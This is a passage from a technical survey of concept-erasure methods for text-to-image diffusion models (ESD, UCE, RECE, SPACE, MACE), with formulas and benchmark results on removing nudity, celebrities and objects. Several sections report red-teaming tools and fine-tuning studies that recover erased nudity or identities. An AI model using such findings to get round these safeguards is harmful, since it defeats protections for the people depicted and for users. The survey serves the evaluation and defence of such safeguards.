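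ESD's target also steers the model away from nudity without specifying what should replace it. In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why images made with negative guidance often still contain the concept. They also doubt that one word can capture what people object to. ESD trains on what the original model draws for "nudity", which may leave out kinds of nude image that the model associates with other words. They instead collect people's judgements of generated images and condense them into a learned token that replaces the word.

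ESD's loss has nevertheless become a standard component of later methods. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, write the same formula for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. These newer models predict a velocity (the direction between noise and finished image), whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise. Ziv and Sharif found that erasure methods, including ESD, work much less well on versions of these models trained to finish an image in one to four steps. One likely reason is that training for speed usually builds the effect of guidance into the weights, which enlarges the bracketed difference between the predictions with and without the prompt and changes its direction. ESD relies on that difference to locate the concept, so it trains towards a distorted target.

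### Which layers to train

The loss leaves open which of the U-Net's weights should change. Gandikota and colleagues propose two versions:

- **ESD-x** trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters.
- **ESD-u** trains all the other layers of the U-Net and leaves cross-attention alone.

A number after the name gives the strength, so ESD-u-3 means ESD-u with $\eta = 3$.

ESD-x mainly changes how the model responds to the words of the prompt. After it erased "Van Gogh", the model no longer produced his style when a prompt named him, and it produced other artists' styles much as before. ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from images in the styles of other painters. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for artists, who may want their own style removed without affecting anyone else's. ESD-x also did well in their user study.

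The effect of ESD-x reaches a little beyond the exact words used in training. Gandikota and colleagues trained five models to erase different paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "a famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted each with "Eiffel Tower". The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model, and in 38 on average from the erased models. They conclude that the method responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to particular words. The results support this to a degree, though the erased models still produced the tower about half as often as the original.

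ESD-u is better suited to erasing nudity because it fine-tunes layers that process the forming image and receive the text only indirectly. During training, these layers process latents in which a naked body is taking shape, and their weights are adjusted to steer the image away from it. The same shapes can appear under a prompt with no sexual words, and the layers have little information to distinguish the two cases, so a change trained on one word spreads to other prompts. This spread is the purpose of the edit when erasing nudity, though it is unwanted when erasing an artist's style.

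Results on the I2P prompts, many of which contain no explicit term, support this. In the sexual category, Gandikota and colleagues found that a combination of Q16 and NudeNet flagged 35% of the original model's images as inappropriate, compared with 23% for ESD-x and 12% for ESD-u, both at strength 3.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite with the "[country] body" prompts, running both versions at strength 3. NudeNet classified 74.2% of the original model's images as nude, 43.3% of ESD-u's and 14.3% of ESD-x's. The reversal may be due to the word "body", which appears in every prompt. The model associates this word closely with nudity, so most of the nudity may come through the text pathway that ESD-x edits. The case for ESD-u is therefore strongest for prompts without such a word, and a developer who expects both kinds of prompt would have to test both versions.

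### From 796 images to 134

For the main test, Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u at strength 1 on the single word "nudity". They then generated one image for each I2P prompt, using the dataset's random seeds and a guidance scale of 7.5. NudeNet has 16 classes of covered and exposed body parts, and they counted detections in nine exposed classes. The number of images with exposed parts fell by 83%, from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417.

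They also checked the male genitalia detections by eye, because NudeNet often detects male genitalia where there are none. In this check, ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion removed male genitalia completely, and version 2.0 removed 60%.

Whether ESD beats Safe Latent Diffusion depends on how one counts. ESD-u came out ahead in the count of exposed body parts. The combined Q16 and NudeNet measure, which Schramowski and colleagues had used, gives a different order for the sexual category:

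| Method | Share flagged, sexual category |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.35 |
| ESD-u, strength 1 | 0.16 |
| SLD Medium | 0.14 |
| ESD-u, strength 3 | 0.12 |
| ESD-u, strength 10 | 0.08 |
| SLD Max | 0.06 |

Here ESD at its standard strength performs slightly worse than Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium setting, and even at strength 10 it doesn't quite match Max. The comparison is uneven because Safe Latent Diffusion steered away from twenty terms, while ESD was trained to avoid only one. Q16's false positives also make the small differences hard to interpret, as before. The abstract's description of the two methods as on a par is fairer than the paper's claim elsewhere that ESD outperforms Safe Latent Diffusion.

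Erasing "nudity" also reduced the share of images flagged in categories where nudity is not the main issue. At strength 1, the share fell from 0.34 to 0.16 for harassment and from 0.40 to 0.25 for hate, but only from 0.43 to 0.37 for violence. Gandikota and colleagues present this as an added benefit. Some of the flagged images may have contained nudity, which would make the drop unsurprising. Otherwise, the drop is a sign that the edit affects much more than nudity, which would be a drawback if it also altered harmless subjects.

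Training ESD-u on all twenty terms in Safe Latent Diffusion's list reduced the violence score further, to 0.24. The score for the sexual category was 0.17, slightly worse than with "nudity" alone.

### How hard to push

Gandikota and colleagues tested how different strengths of the edit affect harmless subjects. They used three erased models to generate 1,000 images of each of ten kinds of object, including golf balls and parachutes, and then checked whether an image classifier could identify the object from among 1,000 possible labels.

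| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity erased | Reduction in accuracy on object images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasure at strength 1 removes most of the nudity, and each further increase removes less while reducing accuracy more. Of the original 796 nude images, about 134 remain at strength 1, 96 at strength 3 and 64 at strength 10. Going from 3 to 10 prevents about 32 more nude images in a set of 4,703, but more than doubles the loss of accuracy on objects. That trade-off might be acceptable in a service for children, but it looks like a poor one for a general-purpose model. Gandikota and colleagues let the choice of strength depend on the application.

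Even at strength 10, 8% of the nude images remain. This share shrinks more slowly than one would expect if stronger training were enough to remove them all. Some I2P prompts probably lead the model to produce nudity in ways that training on the word "nudity" hardly affects.

The usual quality scores only partly reflect the damage. FID on COCO captions improved slightly, from 14.50 for the original model to 13.68 at strength 1, but worsened to 17.27 at strength 3. The improvement may be because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that avoids nudity produces images more like COCO's. The CLIP score was almost the same at strengths 1 and 3 (0.1585 and 0.1586), although the losses on the object test were 7% and 14%.

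The same trade-off appears in autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. *Obliviate* (2026) applies negative guidance to these models. Raising $\eta$ generally strengthened erasure here too, but the best value varied from model to model. Strengths of 2 to 3 worked well for Liquid, with FID close to the original's, while EMU3-Gen lost a great deal of quality at higher strengths. A value of $\eta$ that suits Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore can't be assumed to suit other models.

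### Whether the erasure is permanent

Gandikota and colleagues call the removal permanent, even when users have the weights. On their project page, they also write, more cautiously, that the method is "not easy to circumvent". The experiments described so far show only that the erased model produces less of the target in response to ordinary prompts, which is weaker than either claim. Later work has disputed the claim that the removal is permanent.

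In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a model that has lost the ability to draw something and one that merely avoids drawing it. The team, which included two of ESD's inventors, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, tested ten objects and three artistic styles, but not nudity. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in only 1.0% of ESD-u's images and 3.6% of ESD-x's. They then probed the models for remaining traces in several ways. Under the probe they consider strongest, the figures rose to 31.8% for ESD-u and 65.9% for ESD-x, so they class both as avoidance.

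This fits the training target, which changes how the model responds to a word but does not penalise its underlying ability to draw the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also tracked what the models drew as erasure got stronger. ESD's images moved towards the varied pictures the model makes without a prompt, as expected from a formula that starts with the prediction for an empty prompt. Methods that damaged the ability itself resisted probing better but did more harm to unrelated concepts.

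Later fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when nobody intends it to. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, as a developer might do to add new content. With ESD, a face classifier recognised the erased people in 14% of the images before this fine-tuning and in 95% afterwards. For three erased kinds of object, the recognition rate rose from 19% to 99%. ESD had worked poorly to begin with on a group of unsafe subjects (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment), and the share of flagged images rose from 55% to 84%.

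The tasks did not include nudity, which might behave differently. But the fine-tuning data contained none of the erased people and was not chosen to undo the erasure, so a developer who adapts an ESD model for an innocent purpose would need to repeat the nudity test afterwards. Unified Concept Editing, a closed-form edit, was less fragile in the same celebrity test, going only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

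## Unified Concept Editing: rewriting the text-reading layers with one formula

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that edits cross-attention without training. UCE computes new key and value matrices directly from a formula, whereas ESD-x takes a thousand updates to change how cross-attention responds to a word. The developer supplies a target concept, an anchor concept and a list of concepts to preserve, all as text.

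### Why the matrices work like a lookup

A cross-attention layer computes a key $W_K c$ and a value $W_V c$ from each token's embedding, the vector $c$, and receives no other information about the token. The text encoder runs before the image begins to form, so $c$, the key and the value stay the same at every generation step.

Each matrix therefore works like a lookup table that maps a word's embedding to a fixed set of visual features. To make "nudity" behave like an empty prompt, one can change both matrices so that they map "nudity" to the features they used to return for the empty prompt.

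But the entries of this table are linked, because the matrix multiplies every word's embedding (768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4) by the same weights. An edit that changes the output for one word also changes the output for others, so the formula has to balance these effects.

### The formula

Let $W_0$ be the original key or value matrix and $W$ the new one. $E$ is the set of target concepts, each with an embedding $c_i$ and an anchor embedding $a_i$, and $P$ is the set of concepts to preserve, with embeddings $c_j$. UCE looks for the $W$ that minimises

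$$\sum_{i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - W_0a_i\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_0c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum is small if each target's new output is close to its anchor's old output, and the second is small if each preserved concept's output barely changes.

This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution. The derivative of $\lVert Wc - v\rVert_2^2$ with respect to $W$ is $2(Wc - v)c^\top$. At the minimum the derivatives add up to zero:

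$$\sum_{i \in E}(Wc_i - W_0a_i)c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P}(Wc_j - W_0c_j)c_j^\top = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side gives

$$W\left(\sum_{i \in E}c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P}c_jc_j^\top\right) = \sum_{i \in E}W_0a_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top$$

Call the bracket on the left $N$. Multiplying both sides by its inverse isolates $W$:

$$W = \left(\sum_{i \in E}W_0a_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top\right)N^{-1}$$

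$N$ has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span all 768 dimensions, which a short list cannot do. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues therefore add a small preservation term for each of the 768 coordinate directions. This is equivalent to adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert W - W_0\rVert_F^2$ on any change to the matrix. If the list $P$ is empty, only this penalty protects other concepts, and the formula reduces to that of TIME, an earlier editing method by some of the same researchers.

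UCE applies the formula to the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer. If a concept has several tokens, the edit matches its last token to the anchor's last token. The usual anchor is "art" for an artist and the empty prompt for nudity. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed the edit at 1.2 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 62 minutes for ESD. The UCE edit changes 2.23% of the U-Net's weights. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE later used the same kind of closed-form step to merge separately trained adapters.

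### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates and that the old matrix is $(1, 0)$, so its output is the first coordinate. The target is $(1, 0)$, which has an old output of 1. The anchor's output is 0. The only preserved concept is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has an old output of 0.8.

The new matrix $(w_1, w_2)$ must satisfy two conditions. The target's output must be 0, so $w_1 = 0$. The preserved concept's output must stay at 0.8, so $0.6\,w_2 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 1.33$. The formula gives the same answer, $(0, 1.33)$.

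A concept at $(0, 1)$ that is not on the list has nothing in common with the target, but the edit changes its output from 0 to 1.33. The edit kept the preserved concept by computing its output from the second coordinate instead of the first, which changed the output of every other concept that uses the second coordinate.

One might add $(0, 1)$ to the list, or add the penalty on changes to the matrix. This is what happens:

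| Edit | Target (was 1) | $(0.8, 0.6)$ (was 0.8) | $(0, 1)$ (was 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Preserve both | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Preserve $(0.8, 0.6)$, penalty $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

With both concepts on the list, two weights must satisfy three conditions. The formula can't meet all three exactly, so the target is only partly erased and the first preserved concept loses half its output. A real embedding has far more dimensions, but a list of several hundred concepts can use up many of them.

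### What belongs on the list

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. They show that when UCE erases a single target $c$, it changes the output for any preserved concept in the same direction as the target's output, or in exactly the opposite one. The same algebra applies to an unlisted concept $x$, and the size of its change relative to the target's is

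$$\frac{|c^\top N^{-1}x|}{|c^\top N^{-1}c|}$$

This ratio is 1.33 for $(0, 1)$ in the example. It depends on $N$, and therefore on the whole list, so a concept's resemblance to the target is not enough to judge the risk to that concept.

Their own method allows only changes that leave the listed embeddings' outputs exactly as they were. In tests on ten kinds of object, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 7.8% of images after UCE and 0.8% after their method. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 6.7 percentage points after UCE and 2.4 after their method. But in the two-dimensional example their constraint gives $(0, 1.33)$ again, so it protects listed concepts better but does not necessarily help unlisted ones.

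The edit did not perfectly preserve even the listed concepts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which gives a word a different embedding depending on its position and the words around it. The embedding in a user's prompt therefore differs slightly from the one the edit preserves.

A long and varied list of concepts to preserve also protects concepts that aren't on it. An unlisted embedding's output stays the same if the embedding is a combination of listed ones whose outputs stay the same. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to avoid noticeable changes to artists on neither list. For nudity, the developer has to decide which related subjects to list, because the formula doesn't determine them.

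### Less nudity removed, less damage done

For the nudity test, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues mapped "nudity" to the empty prompt and generated an image for each I2P prompt. UCE reduced the number of images that NudeNet classified as containing nudity by 49%, and ESD-u at strength 1 reduced it by 64%. UCE's results were similar to those of ESD-x, both overall and for individual body parts, which makes sense because both methods edit only cross-attention.

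UCE did less damage to ordinary images than ESD. The team generated images from COCO captions and compared each one with the original model's image using LPIPS, a perceptual distance on which 0 means no difference. UCE scored 0.12, ESD-x 0.18 and ESD-u 0.23. UCE's CLIP score of 31.26 was also the closest to the original model's 31.32, while ESD-u scored 30.45. These CLIP scores are on a different scale from those in the ESD paper.

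Two further results suggest that mapping one word is too narrow. When UCE erased about twenty sensitive terms together, including "sexual" and "bodily fluids", it removed more than ESD-u did. A model that combined the nudity edit with unrelated edits to erase artists and debias professions reduced nudity by 58%, compared with 49% for the nudity edit alone. This may be because some I2P prompts name artists whose styles lead to nudes, or because the larger edit disturbed more images.

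Gong and colleagues repeated the I2P test and counted body parts rather than images. Feet, bellies and armpits make up more than half of their total for the original model. The middle column below therefore includes only breasts (of both sexes), genitals and buttocks.

| Model | All detected parts | Breasts, genitals, buttocks | FID from the original model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 646 | 304 | – |
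| UCE | 186 | 75 | 1.82 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 3.73 |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | 2.82 |

On this count, UCE removes 71% of the detected parts and ESD-u removes 81%. The earlier ESD paper reported 83% for ESD-u, but it counted images rather than body parts. ESD-u can therefore score 64%, 81% or 83% depending on the test, so it is safer to compare methods within one test than across papers. In both of these tests, UCE removes less than ESD-u and changes harmless images less.

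### What a change of vocabulary cannot reach

Like ESD-x, UCE leaves the model's ability to draw bodies largely intact. If a prompt produces nudity through a combination of style, pose and subject, the embeddings of its words may contain little of the component that the edit acts on. The key and value matrices then produce almost the same features as before, and the U-Net generates almost the same image.

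*Receler* (2023), which proposes a competing method, shows examples of this with paraphrased prompts that never name the erased concept. Both UCE and ESD produced images that still contained the target and stayed close to the original model's. These are selected examples without a measured rate, but they are consistent with how UCE's edit works.

The edit also depends on what the model associates with the target word. In 60 images that Gong and colleagues generated with the prompt "nudity", NudeNet found 89 female body parts and only one male body part. On I2P, UCE accordingly removed 82% of the female parts but only 52% of the male ones. A developer who noticed this gap could add terms for male nudity to the targets.

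### RECE: erasing what the first edit left

Gong and colleagues found that UCE's edit is incomplete even within cross-attention. The edited model draws landscapes and other unrelated images when given the word "nudity", but some other embedding may now produce nearly the same keys and values that "nudity" used to produce. In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix maps the target to 0 but maps the vector $(0, 0.75)$ to 1, the target's old output.

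Gong and colleagues' method, Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE), begins with the UCE edit. It then finds the embedding for which the edited matrices produce the output closest to what the original matrices produced for "nudity". This is another least-squares problem with an exact solution. The UCE formula then maps that embedding to the anchor, and the method repeats the search and the edit. For nudity, it stops after three rounds because the newly found embeddings no longer produce nudes and further rounds would only damage the model.

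Erasing these embeddings directly made unrelated images much worse. RECE therefore adds a penalty on the length of the embedding it looks for. An embedding of zero would require no edit, and a short one generally requires a small edit. A stronger penalty kept images closer to the original model's without consistently increasing the amount of remaining nudity.

RECE's three rounds take 3.4 seconds in total and change the same 2.23% of the U-Net's weights. They reduce the number of exposed parts from UCE's 186 to 66, fewer than ESD-u's 121. They also narrow the gap between the removal rates for female and male parts, which are 96% and 82%. However, FID rises moderately, from 1.82 to 2.82.

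Gong and colleagues then used three red-teaming tools, which search for prompts that still produce nudity. Ring-A-Bell, which works without access to the erased model, succeeded 33% of the time against UCE and 13% against RECE. P4D and UnlearnDiff, which use the model's weights, succeeded about 65% of the time against RECE, compared with about 80% against UCE and 63% to 66% against ESD-u. Repeating the edit therefore brings a closed-form method up to about the level of ESD-u on these two harder tests.

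### SPACE: fewer weights for a larger model

Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor, has 340 million weights in its key and value matrices, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. Novello and Tonello (2026) report in *Empty Space* that closed-form edits work less well on it. They suggest this is because information about a concept is spread over large, redundant matrices, and that UCE's penalty makes the problem worse by favouring tiny changes to every weight over large changes to a few.

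Their method, SPACE, adds a second penalty to UCE's objective $\mathcal{L}(W)$, this time on the absolute size of each weight:

$$\min_W\; \mathcal{L}(W) + \kappa\sum_{m,n}|w_{mn}|$$

This penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. It also rules out a one-step solution, because the absolute value has no derivative at zero. SPACE instead alternates between moving the matrix a little in the direction that reduces $\mathcal{L}$ and shrinking every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of −0.05 becomes 0. Momentum from earlier iterations speeds up the process, and 1,000 iterations take less than two minutes on the XL model. Afterwards, 80% to 90% of the weights in these matrices are zero, and the matrices need about 70% less storage.

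Novello and Tonello tested nudity removal on version 1.5 with 142 I2P prompts and several red-team prompt sets. The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity.

| Model | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 98.2% | 71.6% |
| UCE | 39.4% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| RECE | 17.6% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| SPACE, medium | 21.1% | 27.7% | 14.1% |
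| SPACE, strong | 2.8% | 24.5% | 6.3% |

SPACE clearly beats UCE at both settings. Its results against RECE are mixed: RECE does better on Ring-A-Bell, and SPACE's medium setting also does worse than RECE on I2P. On the XL model, SPACE reduced the number of nude images from 61 to 16, compared with 23 for RECE and 37 for UCE. But SPACE's target in that test was "nude woman", with "woman with clothes" as the anchor, while UCE's target was "nudity". Novello and Tonello chose the wording that suited each method, and they report that UCE did worse with SPACE's wording. Some of SPACE's advantage over UCE may still come from its more specific target and anchor.

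There is good evidence that the zeros matter. With $\kappa = 0$, the same 1,000 iterations failed to erase Van Gogh's style from the XL model, and giving more weight to the erasure term in UCE damaged images without erasing the style cleanly. But SPACE also sets to zero weights that have nothing to do with the target, because its penalty applies to the weights themselves, whereas UCE's applies to how much they change. When SPACE erased Van Gogh, a CLIP-based accuracy score for Picasso's style fell from 100% to 58%, compared with 98% after UCE.

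Juggernaut-XL, a fine-tuned version of the XL model, shows the same trade-off for nudity. The original model produced 78 nude images, and after editing with UCE it produced 55. At the two settings where SPACE changed harmless images about as much as UCE did, the model produced 48 and 51, only slightly fewer. SPACE's strongest setting reduced the count to 19, but the distance from the original model's harmless images rose from 0.004 to 0.011, as measured by KID (a relative of FID). Much of SPACE's gain on this model therefore comes from accepting more damage to harmless images, and a developer would need to measure that damage on version 1.5 too before judging the strong setting there.

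## MACE: erasing many concepts with one small adapter each

Removing 100 people or artists from a model causes problems that don't appear in single-concept tests. Fine-tuning on one target after another tends to undo earlier erasures, and fine-tuning on all of them together makes the updates interfere with each other. Lu and colleagues designed MACE ("mass concept erasure") to avoid both problems. Like UCE, MACE changes only the key and value matrices of cross-attention. It starts with a closed-form edit, then trains a small separate adapter for each target, and then computes a single set of weights that replaces all the adapters.

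### Traces of the target in the other words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEED* that the text encoder spreads a word's meaning to the vectors of later tokens, but not earlier ones. In "a puppy on the grass", the vectors for "on", "the", "grass" and the marker that ends the prompt therefore all contain some information about the puppy.

Lu and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the vector for "puppy" with a copy of the closing marker's vector. Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy, and the attention maps of the remaining words showed its outline. The replacement also carried information about the puppy, because the closing marker's vector encodes the whole prompt. But every prompt includes that marker, so an edit that changes only the response to "puppy" leaves the information in the marker and the other words in place.

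MACE's first stage removes them. It takes prompts that contain the target, which GPT-4 helps to write, and swaps the target for an anchor concept, so that "an airplane at dusk" might become "a sky at dusk". Let $e_i$ be the embedding of a surrounding word in the first prompt and $g_i$ the embedding of the same word in the second. The new matrix $W'$ minimises

$$\sum_{i}\lVert W'e_i - Wg_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{j}\lVert W'p_j - Wp_j\rVert_2^2$$

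where $W$ is the original matrix, the $p_j$ are embeddings to preserve, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much preservation counts.

This stage solves the same least-squares problem as UCE but for different words, so it also has an exact solution. It redirects the words around the target and doesn't remap the target's own key and value, as UCE would, because other concepts may depend on the same phrase. The embeddings to preserve normally come from COCO captions, and the developer can add particular people or artists.

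### Silencing the word itself

For the target word, MACE uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a trainable matrix to a fixed weight matrix. This added matrix is the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BD$. Lu and colleagues use rank 1, the smallest possible, so $B$ is a single column and $D$ a single row. For a key matrix of 320 by 768, training adjusts 1,088 numbers instead of 245,760.

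The training material is eight images of the target, which the original model generates. Grounded-SAM, a tool that outlines whatever object a text describes, marks where the target appears in each. Training adds noise to an image up to some step $t$, runs the edited model on it and reads off the attention maps for the target's tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{l}\lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M\rVert_F^2$$

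Here $S$ is the set of tokens in the target phrase, $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map of token $i$ in layer $l$, and $M$ is the mask, which is 1 inside the outlined region and 0 outside. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose "cat" has attention weights of 0.6 and 0.5 at two locations inside the cat's outline and 0.1 at one location outside it. The loss is $0.6^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.61$. Training lowers the first two weights, and the third does not count toward the loss. Most adapters need only 50 updates.

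Unlike ESD's loss, this loss contains no noise prediction. It only stops the word from influencing the places where the target would form. The attention weights at each location add up to 1, so any weight taken from "cat" goes to other tokens. If those tokens still carried traces of the cat, the extra weight would strengthen those traces, so it makes sense to remove them first.

### Sparing other people called Bill

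Lu and colleagues train the adapters mostly on later generation steps, when the model has settled on a particular face. They want to leave the early steps unchanged because a portrait of Bill Clinton could still become one of Bill Murray at that stage.

Stable Diffusion's training uses 1,000 noise levels, where a high $t$ means almost pure noise, and generation counts down from there. MACE draws $t$ with the probability

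$$\xi(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sigma\big(\gamma(t - t_1)\big) - \sigma\big(\gamma(t - t_2)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the settings are $t_1 = 200$, $t_2 = 400$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. The curve is a broad hump between 200 and 400. A value of 300 is almost 150 times as likely as 500. In a run of 50 generation steps, the hump covers roughly steps 30 to 40. Training also mostly skips the last steps, since 100 is as unlikely as 500.

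Training on later steps protects the early steps only indirectly, by not optimising the adapter for them. The changed matrices still act at every step, not just from step 30 onward. Lu and colleagues add that the benefit is small when there are few targets, or many targets with no words in common.

### Merging the adapters

The simplest way to combine 100 adapters is to average them, but this also averages their side effects. Suppose two adapters each reduce the output for their own target from 1 to 0 and for every other name from 1 to 0.2. Their average reduces the output to 0.1 for both targets, but also to 0.2 for people who were not meant to be erased.

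MACE instead looks for one matrix $W^*$ that gives each target the output its own adapter would give, and gives preserved concepts the output of the original matrix:

$$\min_{W^*}\; \sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\lVert W^*e_{ij} - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert W^*p_j - Wp_j\rVert_2^2$$

There are $q$ targets, $\Delta W_i$ is the adapter for target $i$, and $e_{i1}$ to $e_{ip}$ are embeddings from prompts about that target. Finding the merged matrix is again a least-squares problem with an exact solution. In the example, if the three embeddings don't overlap, the merged matrix maps both targets to 0 and keeps the other person at 1.

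The published formula has $e_j$ without the index $i$. Read literally, it would give every adapter the same embeddings, and the plain average that the method is meant to avoid would minimize the first sum. Lu and colleagues explain in the text that each target's embeddings go into its own adapter, so $e_j$ should also have the index $i$.

The merged matrix is the same size as the original, so the erased model needs no extra parts and should run at its original speed. However, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) measured 4.3 to 19.2 seconds per image with MACE in *EMMA*, a benchmark for erasure methods, compared with about 2.5 for the original model. Since the merged model does the same calculations as the original, the slowdown more likely comes from the software around it.

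### One hundred celebrities

Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face classifier, could recognise in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased up to 100 of them, with "a person" as the anchor, and kept the other 100 for comparison. For the full test they generated 25 images of each person from five prompts, including ones for a sketch, an oil painting and an official photo.

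Let $\text{Acc}_e$ be the share of images in which the detector still recognises an erased celebrity, and $\text{Acc}_s$ the same share for retained ones. The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity:

$$H_c = \frac{2}{(1 - \text{Acc}_e)^{-1} + (\text{Acc}_s)^{-1}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. A method that erased everyone on the list but left only 32% of the others recognisable would score about 48, compared with 66 under an ordinary average.

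The team then tested versions of MACE with stages missing. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5 | 93.9 | 6.8 |
| First-stage edit only | 67.8 | 85.1 | 46.7 |
| Edit and adapters, simple merging | 0.1 | 32.2 | 48.7 |
| Edit and adapters, closed-form fusion | 18.7 | 61.8 | 70.2 |
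| All four stages | 4.3 | 84.6 | 89.8 |

Simple merging erases almost everyone, including most people on the retained list. This suggests that the adapters share a lot, perhaps a general tendency to suppress names, and that averaging preserves it. Closed-form fusion recovers many of the retained faces. Concentrating on later steps then improves both columns, so it seems to do more than spare people with shared names. Lu and colleagues think it also makes the 50 updates more efficient. Every version includes the first-stage edit, so the experiment doesn't show how well the adapters would work without it.

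A second experiment compared adapting the keys, the values, or both. Adapting both gave a score of 89.8, and adapting only the keys gave 83.8. Adapting only the values gave 55.6, because the detector then recognised just 38.7% of the retained images. A layer's values don't affect its own attention map, so they can lower the loss only by changing the image features from which later layers compute their queries. This indirect effect may explain the damage. Stopping after five updates raised the values-only score to 83.7, still well below the score for adapting both.

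Lu and colleagues put the 100 retained celebrities on the list of concepts to preserve, so the specificity figure measures how well MACE preserves celebrities on that list. It doesn't measure what happens to celebrities who are on neither that list nor the list of concepts to erase.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with their own method, SPEED, a closed-form edit that allows only changes with no effect on preserved concepts. Their harmonic means for MACE are close to the original ones:

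| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83.1 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 92.8 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 93.4 | 92.3 | 89.6 | 5 seconds |

MACE's score falls as more concepts are erased. Lu and colleagues also found this when they increased the number of erased celebrities from 10 to 100, and they warn that it could become a problem with thousands of concepts. Most of the fall comes from the model getting worse at generating people it was meant to retain. The detector's recognition rate for these people dropped from 87.7% with 10 celebrities erased to 80.2% with 100, while the rate for erased people rose only from 1.6% to 4.8%.

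UCE erased all the targets in this test but ruined the rest of the model. In Lu and colleagues' version, too, its image quality collapsed when more than ten celebrities were erased. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to UCE, because its inventors preserved at least 500 artists when erasing ten, whereas Lu and colleagues gave it only 100 people to preserve. ESD made the celebrities unrecognisable, but often by drawing something other than a face. A landscape is a less natural response to a request for an erased actor than a stranger's portrait, but the harmonic mean doesn't reflect this difference.

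The choice of anchor seems to matter little for MACE. *SELECT* (2025) replaced "a person" with an individually chosen anchor for each celebrity. Erasure became slightly stronger and retention slightly worse, and the score fell from 87.3 to 86.3.

Newer methods outperform MACE on this test. Xiong and colleagues report about 96.5 for Semantic Surgery at 100 celebrities, although that method leaves the weights unchanged. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) repeats the test with another weight edit that, like SPEED, is much faster than MACE. Speed matters most to a developer who has to update the list often, while half an hour matters little for a single release.

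Even if a detector still recognises a face, the rest of the picture may have changed. When Li and colleagues erased only Snoopy, the FID between SpongeBob images before and after the edit was 103 with MACE and 30 with UCE. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) likewise criticises MACE for distorting retained identities. MACE's advantage over UCE in specificity therefore applies to long lists of targets, but not to every single-concept edit.

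### Ten everyday objects

To test generality, Lu and colleagues used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with categories such as airplane, cat and truck. They erased one class at a time and generated 200 images for its name, 200 for each of three synonyms and 200 for each of the nine other classes. CLIP then classified the images. The harmonic mean here combines efficacy, generality and specificity, and the table gives averages over the ten classes, in percent.

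| Method | Recognised by name | Recognised by synonym | Other classes recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 | – |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 | 85.5 |
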